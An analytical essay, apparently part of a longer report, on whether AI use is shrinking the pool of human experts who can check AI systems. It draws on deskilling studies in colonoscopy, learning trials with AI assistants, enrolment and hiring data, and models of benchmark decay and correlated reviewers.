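No official statistic counts the people who can do a job without AI. Licensing bodies count doctors and payroll surveys count jobs, but neither shows whether the people counted could still work without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap for learners. Records of how people use AI mostly show them applying skills they already have, while the experiments that measure learning are small. The evidence on the supply of experts therefore comes from studies of particular skills and from figures on hiring, enrolment and pay.

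Evaluators could run short of experts because practising experts lose skill, trainees never gain it, or experts sell their time to somebody else.

### Do practising experts lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen.

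*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

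The study took place inside a randomised trial. Once the centres had the tool, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. But the study's main comparison was between patients examined before the tool arrived and patients examined after, and they were not randomly assigned to those groups. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skill, therefore lists the study as observational.

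The two groups of patients differed. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but its median age was three years lower, and younger people tend to have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. Other differences are harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covered 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors had begun to hurry.

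Another figure in the study makes me suspect that the patients had changed. In the second period, doctors who were using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI normally raises the detection rate, by about eight percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the later rates would be low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had already lost skill by using it.

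Critics also object that two secondary measures did not fall significantly, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports. I don't find this objection very strong. The average number of adenomas per examination fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the 21% relative drop in the detection rate. This fall was not statistically significant because the number varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but a 20% fall would have been only 0.012, which is smaller than the margin of error of 0.03.

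A better reason for doubt is that a few doctors account for much of the fall. The rate for the 14 men fell by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. The rate for the five women fell by 15.1 points, from 37.5% to 22.4%. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women's skill more. The women had started with an unusually high rate, and such rates tend to be closer to the average on a second measurement.

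A later study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
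|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. They still seemed to do better afterwards, but this gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. It had appeared because some doctors with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase.

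The Norwegian result does not directly contradict the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could be temporary, since a doctor who expects help on most days may search less carefully on the others and recover once the tool is gone. The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some harm from AI.

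Even a real fall in detection would not necessarily mean that doctors had become worse overall. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with a reliable tool may pay less attention to spotting growths and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They recommend that doctors regularly work for periods with the AI switched off to preserve their ability to detect growths unaided. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

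Few other studies measure how well professionals work without AI after they have used it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' reasoning. Of the nine studies behind its main findings, only the Polish one tested doctors in this way, and Sánchez classifies its result as a signal that needs testing. In software, the developers who turned down METR's experiment were unwilling to work without AI, but that doesn't show they had lost the ability to do so.

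### What earlier technologies did to skill

The worry that automation erodes skill is much older than chatbots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

There is some evidence for this from aviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual skills but became worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Most expert work in AI evaluation is more like diagnosing failures than manual flying. For example, a biologist checking an answer key has to notice that something is wrong and work out why.

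Studies of other technologies suggest the opposite. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. An analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults linked the use of everyday technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But we can't infer much about specialists from either finding, because schools that allow calculators usually also teach arithmetic by hand, and older people in good cognitive health are more likely to use a computer in the first place.

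AI may also leave users much less to practise than a calculator does. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can choose the method, carry it out and write up the conclusion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats this as a plausible hypothesis with little evidence so far.

### What trainees learn when AI does the work

Trainees are easier to study, because researchers can give some of them AI at random and then test everyone without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) did this with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All of them knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They used Trio to build two features, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

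The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. Because the study was small, the margin of error on the 17-point gap is roughly 13 points either way. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. AI saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, so the result was not in their employer's commercial interest.

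How much the engineers learned seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026). In Anthropic's own account, the engineers who learned most asked for explanations or follow-up details. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners.

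A much larger trial does not quite show that AI prevents learning, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of that. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned 986 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to use ChatGPT or ordinary web resources for data science tasks outside their usual work, and 487 people completed both of their 90-minute tasks. The ChatGPT group scored 18 to 49 percentage points higher, depending on the task, and did about as well on coding as the firm's own data scientists.

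When the consultants then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the two groups did equally well. The trial shows that people can produce specialist work with ChatGPT without acquiring the skill behind it. It is unclear whether ChatGPT made them learn less, because the comparison group had only the same few hours and may also have learned very little. The ChatGPT group also became worse than the others at predicting which problems the model could solve.

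Trials with students have had mixed results. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports lower retention among programming students who had used AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews randomised trials. In one, a ten-session coding course for beginners aged 10 to 17, using AI made no detectable difference to scores on a test taken without it. In another, dental students in Wuhan did better in a week of practical training with ChatGPT.

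| Trial | People | During practice | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers | No significant time saved with AI | 50% with AI, 67% without |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | 55 students | 89% with AI, 69% without | After 48 hours: 39% with AI, 52% without |
| Wiles and colleagues | 487 consultants | 18 to 49 points higher with AI | No difference |
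| Coding course | 69 beginners | Much better with AI | 61% with AI, 63% without |
| Dental training | 187 students | Not compared | Better with AI, by 0.67 standard deviations |

If scores in the dental study follow a bell curve, the average student in the ChatGPT group did better than about 75% of the comparison group. ChatGPT supplemented instructional videos, and the students still had to learn the manual skills themselves. In the programming trials, however, the AI could do what the learners were supposed to be learning.

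The design of an AI tool also affects how much its users learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in high-school mathematics where pupils with an unrestricted chatbot did better during practice but worse on a later test without it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm.

Shorter practice may also explain part of the loss. On one task, the programming students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average, and those with AI worked for 5.9. Students who practice for half as long would probably learn less whatever tool they used. At work, a trainee might use the saved time to learn from a second problem, or might finish more tasks without learning much from any of them. Short trials cannot show which is more common.

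None of these trials follows people through years of training, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. Medicine also lacks this long-term evidence. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps trainees detect more adenomas. It says the priority for future research is to find out how well trainees who learn with AI perform without it after training.

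*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI. The paper distinguishes "never-skilling", its term for missed training, from "mis-skilling", in which a trainee learns something wrong and mistakes it for real competence. In one experiment it cites, medical students who read misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who had no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. Mis-skilled people could be a particular problem for evaluators, because they have the right qualifications and do not know that their skills are lacking.

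### Fewer ways into a profession

Trainees also need somebody to hire them. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

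If employers keep their experienced staff but stop hiring, the number of experts holds steady for years while the number of people learning to replace them falls. An evaluator recruiting lawyers with 14 years' experience would not notice a difference until the late 2030s.

The report names AI as a possible cause but does not estimate how many of the jobs would exist without it. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have replaced many staff with it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. AI may well have become a more important cause since then, but a comparison with an old trend cannot separate its effect from the others. "White-collar" also covers far more than the professions evaluators recruit from, including much clerical work.

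The fall in the number of people entering training is clearer in computing. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate enrolment fell by 18% and graduate enrolment by 27%. These figures imply that undergraduate enrolment fell by about 7% in the first year, so the undergraduate decline has accelerated.

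Journalists attribute the fall in computing enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. This is plausible, because total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students seem to be avoiding computing in particular. But the enrolment figures do not record students' reasons. Students may avoid computing because AI has taken the junior jobs, because they expect it to, or because technology companies are hiring less for other reasons. Graduate programmes also depend heavily on students from abroad, whose numbers change with visa policy. Students who give up computing may study biology instead, which would eventually increase the supply of biologists.

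AI can also reduce training within a job. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California at Santa Barbara points out that senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, but the same tools can harm younger workers who benefit from collaborating with experts. A senior engineer who used to give the simple parts of a project to a junior colleague and correct the work can now give those parts to a model. The junior may still be employed full-time, so employment statistics would not show the lost training.

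### A profession that kept growing

Radiology shows that AI can spread through a profession without shrinking it. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon do better. In 2025, US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than in 2024, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. Radiologists do much besides reading images, and cheaper or faster scans can lead doctors to order more of them.

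The number of people in a profession can grow without the expert pool growing, because the pool includes only those who can work unaided. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez describes, AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44%, and the screening programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. A hospital would have good reason to adopt such a system, but its radiologists would then read fewer scans per patient, and fewer without AI. The colonoscopy studies have not settled whether this would make them worse at reading scans.

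### Who else wants the experts' time

Even experts who keep their skills may be too busy to help with evaluation. AI developers hire specialists to produce training data as well as tests, and the two jobs need many of the same people. For example, a chemist who can write questions that today's models get wrong can also write questions for training the next model.

Esposito and Zhang studied pay for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, using data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals and supplies them for AI training and evaluation. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour from this work than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% in the top quarter for difficulty and scarce credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks.

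Esposito and Zhang read this pattern as a sign that expert judgment is scarce. Even after they allowed for field, credentials and experience, the premium for the hardest tasks was 28 percentage points higher than the premium for the easiest. But micro1 sells this labour and benefits if customers believe that it is scarce. Freelancers also usually charge more per hour than employees earn, because they have no paid holidays or guaranteed work. Most importantly, the figures don't track changes in pay over time, so they cannot show that experts are becoming scarcer.

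Evaluators may still be at a disadvantage when they compete with other buyers. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever pays for a good benchmark receives only part of its value, because regulators, customers and rival developers can all use the results. Suppose a benchmark is worth $1 million to society but only $200,000 to the organisation that pays for it. That organisation will spend at most $200,000, so a developer who keeps the whole benefit of a training dataset worth $500,000 can outbid it, even though the benchmark is worth twice as much to society.

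The same pay also attracts people to the work, and many professions seem to have plenty of willing experts. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied to write tasks for GDPval. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, even though most of the questions won no prize. Companies that supply experts advertise large networks, but these may include people who signed up and never took a job.

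Evaluators can also get more expert time without more experts. If specialists who spend two hours a week on evaluation agree to spend four, the supply of expert time doubles. Professions that spend only a tiny share of their time on evaluation have plenty of room to do more. GDPval takes about 45 hours of grading per occupation for each model, which is a tiny amount for a profession with hundreds of thousands of members but could be a serious burden for a specialty with a dozen.

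However, higher pay cannot quickly produce new specialists. Esposito and Zhang point out that elite evaluators need years of professional practice, and that many less expert people cannot replace a few very good ones. Evaluators also need to know how AI models fail, which an excellent surgeon may never have had reason to learn. Experienced evaluators could teach a surgeon this in much less time than it takes to train a new surgeon.

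### Practising experts, trainees and narrow specialties

There is no good evidence yet of a widespread loss of skill among practising experts. The Polish study is a reason to test for one, and the Norwegian study suggests that any loss may fade once people stop using AI. Both studies concern a single visual task and an older kind of AI that marks images, so they provide little evidence about lawyers or biologists who now hand whole pieces of reasoning to a chatbot.

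The evidence about trainees is stronger, but it covers only short periods. People who let AI do a task can produce good work while learning little, and in several trials they learned less than people who worked alone. Fewer people are also entering computing in the United States, though the cause is uncertain.

Fewer entrants would shrink a profession only slowly. Suppose careers last *L* years and a profession is stable, with as many people joining as leaving. If the number of entrants falls by a share *x* and stays down, then after *t* years the profession has lost

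x × t / L

of its members. With 30-year careers and a 12% fall, that is 0.12 × 10 / 30, or 4% after ten years, counting from when the missing students would have started work. If, on the other hand, AI left one in ten practising experts unable to work without it, the pool would shrink by 10% as soon as that happened. A loss of skill among practising experts is therefore the less well-supported danger but potentially the much faster one.

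Averages like these mean little in a narrow specialty. A field with 12 experts and 30-year careers needs about four newcomers a decade to replace those who leave, and by chance it might get two or six. One retirement removes 8% of the field. None of the trials covers experts in fields this small, and employment statistics are too coarse to identify them. These fields had very few experts before AI, and nobody has yet shown whether AI is making them smaller.

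## How a smaller supply of experts would weaken each check

If a field lost half its experts tomorrow, its benchmarks would keep working for a while, because the questions and answer keys already exist. The loss would begin to matter when the benchmarks needed new questions. Esposito and Zhang describe this with an equation for a benchmark's *validity*, meaning how well its questions tell the leading models apart:

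next year's validity = (1 − depreciation) × this year's validity + renewal.

Depreciation is the share of its validity that a benchmark loses each year. Esposito and Zhang assume it rises as models improve, as questions leak, and as developers tune their models to the benchmark. Renewal is the validity that new questions add. It depends on access to top experts, on spending, and on how accountable the organisation behind the benchmark is.

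They give no numbers for the equation, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose depreciation and renewal are both 0.4. A benchmark with a validity of 1 then stays at 1, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 = 1. If a shortage of experts halves renewal to 0.2, validity falls to 0.8 after one year, 0.68 after two and 0.61 after three. It approaches 0.5, which is renewal divided by depreciation, and two-fifths of the eventual loss comes in the first year. If models also began to improve faster, raising depreciation to 0.6, validity would fall towards 0.33.

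Lower validity makes scores noisier. In Esposito and Zhang's model, halving validity doubles the random error in a score. If two AI models' true abilities are six points apart and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of two points, the weaker model will score higher about 2% of the time. With twice the error, it will do so about 14% of the time.

Nobody has tested the most important assumption here, that halving the number of experts would halve renewal. Renewal might fall by less than half if better pay or AI tools let the remaining experts write more questions. It could also fall by more than half if the people who left were the ones who wrote the hardest questions. Esposito and Zhang list the link between evaluators' credentials and the difficulty of their questions as an open problem.

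Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on depreciation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They studied 60 text benchmarks and measured how hard it was to tell the top five models apart, given the statistical error in their scores. They classed 29 as highly saturated. The highly saturated share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years, a difference that could be due to chance. One might expect a much steeper rise if benchmarks lost 40% of their validity every year with no renewal, since they would keep only 8% after five years. But the sample consisted mainly of benchmarks that people still used, so many that wore out quickly would be missing.

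Akhtar and colleagues also found that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. This fits the idea that expert work keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but the comparison is difficult because crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation. This is weak evidence against the assumption that benchmarks lose their value faster when their questions are public, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

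### Why narrow fields would run short first

An evaluator does not need a whole profession, only enough people who are qualified, free and willing. Suppose a question needs three reviewers, and each qualified person agrees to help with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. In a field of 15 people, the chance of finding at least three is one minus the chances of finding none, one or two:

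1 − 0.206 − 0.343 − 0.267 = 0.18, or 18%.

The table gives the chance for fields of different sizes, and for people who are more willing to help.

| Qualified people | Each agrees with probability 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 59% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 15 | 18% | 60% | 87% |

If a field shrank from 60 people to 30, it would fill the panel three times in five instead of nearly always, but a profession of 60,000 could lose half its members and still fill it every time.

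In the table, doubling people's willingness to help makes up for halving their number, so higher pay or less tedious work could keep a small field usable. But in a field of 15, each person would have to agree more than a third of the time to bring the chance up to 95%. The assumption of independence also overstates the chance for small fields, because their members often work in the same few laboratories and are busy in the same weeks, and some of them may have written the question.

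Training more people is a slow remedy. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, work out how large a reserve an organisation needs if it plans to start training only once a shortage appears. In their example, a tenth of the existing capability disappears each period, and new training first helps in the fourth period after it begins. To meet its requirement until then, the organisation has to start with

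1 / 0.9³ = 1.372 times

what it needs. If the periods are years and a red-teaming programme always needs ten specialists, it must have 14 at the outset. Four years is optimistic for many sciences. If it took eight years to train a specialist, the programme would need 21.

Checking can also stop before the experts run out, because it becomes too expensive. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that if fewer junior staff gain deep experience, each check will eventually cost more, even in fields where checking works well today. Suppose 5% of a model's reports contain a mistake that would cost $2,000. Reviewing a report is then worth up to $100. A company would pay a specialist $80 per review but would stop if the price rose to $120, even if plenty of specialists were still available.

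### Reviewers who share an AI's mistakes

A field can keep all its experts and still lose much of the benefit of asking several of them if they rely on the same AI model. Three independent reviewers who are each right 85% of the time reach the right majority verdict in 94% of cases. If all three adopt the answer of an equally accurate AI model in the same 60% of cases, that falls to 89%. Adding more reviewers would hardly help. Even a panel so large that it never made a mistake on its own would be right only 91% of the time, because it would still copy the AI's errors in those 60% of cases.

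The less reliable panel would also look more reliable, because its members would agree more often. Reviewers who share the AI's answers agree unanimously in 85% of cases, compared with 62% for independent reviewers of this quality. But about one in nine of their unanimous verdicts is wrong, compared with about one in 180 for the independent reviewers. An evaluator who rechecked only the items on which reviewers who share the AI's answers disagree would miss most of the errors.

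Panels made up of AI models already show this pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges were all wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items, where independent judges would be expected to share fewer than one such failure. A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 votes. In the example of the three reviewers, the correlation is 0.6, and the panel is worth 1.4 votes.

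Even a weak correlation between advisers makes it much more likely that all of them will be wrong on the same item. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 will be wrong once in 20 million items. With a correlation of 0.2, all 14 will be wrong about once in 2,000 items.

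In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in quotations from community discussions, some with a model's suggested labels and some without. People who saw the suggestions often adopted them, and they became more confident but no faster. When the researchers used their labels as an answer key, models scored significantly higher than they did against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

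These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and specialists may be harder to sway. But *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, cites research in which a model's suggestions lowered people's accuracy whenever the model was wrong. An answer key made with a model's suggestions favours that model, and probably others that make similar mistakes.

### Which checks would weaken first

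No study has followed a field through a shortage of experts and recorded which evaluations failed, so the order in the table is inferred from how often each check needs experts.

| Check | When a shortage would affect it | What the evaluator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist red-teaming | At the next test | Nobody suitable is free, or a less suitable panel finds less |
| Grading by hand | At the next test | Grades arrive late or not at all |
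| Human baseline | Gradually, with each new panel | Models pull further ahead of people |
| Question writing | When the benchmark next needs harder questions | Few good submissions |
| Stored answer key | When an error, or a change in the field, needs an expert to spot it | Probably nothing |

A shortage of experts would affect red-teaming first, because evaluators can reuse so little of it. If SecureBio could not find three suitable biologists in the month before a release, it would have to delay the test, cancel it, or use people from a neighbouring field. The last option is the most worrying because a microbiologist with no experience of viruses might not recognise dangerous advice from a model about growing them, and the published report would look much the same as one by virologists.

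Evaluators can replace hand grading with a model grader, and while it works they may hardly miss the experts. Gan and Gan show how this can leave an organisation exposed. In their model, a better automated checker reduces the benefit of human skill while the checker is running, so the organisation spends less on keeping its staff in practice. They simulate organisations with a weaker and a stronger checker:

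| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the stronger checker does better overall because failures are uncommon and its staff recover much of their skill once they have to work unaided. The figures come from assumed rates of learning and forgetting, not from a real workplace, but they describe a plausible risk for an evaluator whose model grader becomes unreliable when a new kind of task or a much stronger model arrives. That is also when the evaluator most needs the experts who used to do the grading.

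Human baselines would drift instead of failing, with each new panel perhaps scoring a little lower than the last.

Question writing could fail earlier than its place in the table suggests. FrontierMath's hardest section lasted only 14 months, so a benchmark at the limit of what models can do may need new questions before anyone measures a new baseline. The size of the field also matters, and question writing in a speciality with 15 members would probably fail before hand grading of legal memos does.

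Stored answer keys come last because they need upkeep only where an answer is wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) show how an experiment can appear to go well with a doubtful key. They asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI model. The students' accuracy, scored against labels from a public repository, rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI. But the model had learned from the same repository's labels. If it had picked up their errors, a student who repeated one of its mistakes could be marked correct.

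One radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels. After discussing their disagreements, they placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful category between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, AI raised the students' accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. The new grades may not be better than the repository's, because the three readers often disagreed before their discussion and their grades were more severe. Even so, the improvement with AI was statistically significant only with the original labels, and without the second set the researchers would have had less reason to doubt it.

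### High scores that nobody can confirm

Ahmad Al-Dahle, the chief technology officer of Airbnb, argues in a guest essay for VentureBeat that models could keep scoring well on benchmarks for a decade after the last person who understood a subject had retired. The models would have learned from that person's work, so their answers would still look expert. But people could no longer confirm, correct or extend those answers, and the scores would not show this.

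Al-Dahle contrasts law and medicine with Go, which an AI system could teach itself to play at a superhuman level because the rules never change and every game ends in a clear win or loss. Laws and courts' interpretations of them change, and it can take years to learn whether a diagnosis was right. He concludes that models in these fields need people to judge their work, and adds that companies have automated the junior jobs in which people used to learn to do this.

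He thinks rubrics do not solve the problem because experts cannot write down all of their judgment. An experienced lawyer may sense that something is wrong with a contract before they can say what.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating routine work increases the amount of output to check while reducing the number of people who learn to check it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about university mathematics. It points out that AI is most useful for unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments, which have no quick check. Verifying such an argument requires understanding it fully, and that kind of competence is what studying with AI is least likely to build. Someone who lacks it may not even realise that an answer needs checking.

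Al-Dahle's "decade" seems too long for fields with active benchmarks. A high score is informative only while some models still fall short of it, and recent benchmarks have lasted a year or two. An evaluator would soon notice that the old test no longer distinguished between models and would look for somebody to write a harder one. If they couldn't find anyone, the problem would be obvious. The silent loss he describes is more likely where nobody is trying to renew a benchmark, or where there has never been one.

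Much of the economy may be in that position. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches the prompts in 29 benchmarks to the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and their tasks. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts test it. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

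| Job family | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Law | 5 of 7 |
| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Mercor recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI and publishes its own benchmarks, so it gains if customers believe the gaps are large. The map also leaves out many benchmarks, partly because Mercor limited the number from each job family. It chose only benchmarks that models had not yet saturated and that have them carry out work instead of answering questions, so exam-style medical tests would not count. Mercor says that any incomplete list makes coverage look too low, and calls the results provisional.

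The true coverage is therefore higher than 5% of tasks, by an unknown amount. But five prompts is a very low bar for calling a task covered. If the experts in one of the other 715 occupations lost their unaided skill, these benchmarks would give later evaluators almost no record of the experts' judgment.

### How few people evaluations need

The best reason to doubt that a shortage of experts would do much harm is that evaluations use so few of them. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, needed 86 practising physicians from leading Chinese hospitals. China has millions of doctors, and would still have enough to label a similar benchmark if it lost half of them. About 132 professionals across 44 occupations can grade a new model on GDPval.

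A small amount of expert time can also support a large evaluation. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used an AI system to recalculate the answers to 887 clinical questions and had physicians' own answers for just 50 of them. Many people also seem willing to do this kind of work. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor says it took on 30,000 contractors in 2025, with advertised rates of up to $150 an hour for finance experts.

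This objection is convincing for large professions as far as numbers go, because an evaluator who needs three accountants will find them in any plausible future. It is much weaker for the fields that the most specialised tests draw on, such as virology or nuclear weapons design, where there may be a few dozen experts in total and some may not be allowed to help.

Relying on a small sample of expert judgments also makes estimates less reliable. Suppose physicians agreed with an AI system on 45 of 50 sampled answers. The true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, so physicians might reject between about 40 and 190 of the full 887 answers. Narrowing that range takes more of the physicians' time, and each mistake they make affects the estimate more when they check only 50 answers.

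A large profession does not protect an evaluator from shared mistakes either. If most accountants come to rely on the same AI model, their judgments will not be independent, even if the evaluator hires 300 of them instead of three. The evaluator would have to find accountants who still work without AI, or supervise accountants to make sure they don't use it. The main concern in small professions is therefore whether there are enough experts, while in large ones it is whether experts can and do work without AI.

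### Signs that a check is weakening

An evaluator can detect some of this early by keeping inexpensive records. The simplest is a count of how many reviewer places stay empty and for how long, broken down by field and role because totals can hide a shortage in one group. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a large AI research conference, rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, partly because the conference began requiring authors to review. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so each handled an average of 14.1 submissions instead of 11.6. A benchmark could likewise have plenty of people to label items but too few to settle disputes.

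A growing share of unresolved items is another warning that experts are scarce, though it can also mean that the questions have become harder or the reviewers more honest. In HLE-Verified, the tags on unresolved questions also show where experts are missing. A sudden fall in the share isn't always an improvement, because reviewers who consult the same chatbot will disagree less and leave fewer items unresolved.

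Evaluators therefore need to record during the review whether reviewers used AI. For *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026), two volunteers checked 200 of the benchmark's questions, and the files they returned included a script for querying a model. Bayram could not establish afterwards whether either of them had run it, so he declined to present the audit as independent human judgment. One reviewer's records also left 25 of the 200 questions unresolved. Both reviewers were native Turkish speakers with degrees, but neither was a specialist in the subjects, which spanned 58 sections.

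Paying and monitoring reviewers does not stop all of them from using AI to do their work. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, but a spokeswoman said some had still been caught using AI to rate AI, according to Futurism, which cites an interview in the Wall Street Journal.

The most direct sign is a fall in how well reviewers do without AI. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that experts have otherwise verified, then counting how many the reviewers find. The test should include clean cases too, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Signal detection theory combines the two results in one number:

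d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of clean cases wrongly rejected),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of clean cases has a d′ of 1.64. One who catches 80% but wrongly rejects 20% has a d′ of 1.68. The second reviewer is more suspicious, and hardly any better at telling good work from bad.

Small tests will miss small declines in how well reviewers tell errors from clean cases (d′). With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. If reviewers' false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the share of errors they caught would have to fall from 50% to about 25% before two such tests could clearly show a decline. Evaluators could detect a smaller decline by pooling results from many reviewers or testing the same reviewers repeatedly.

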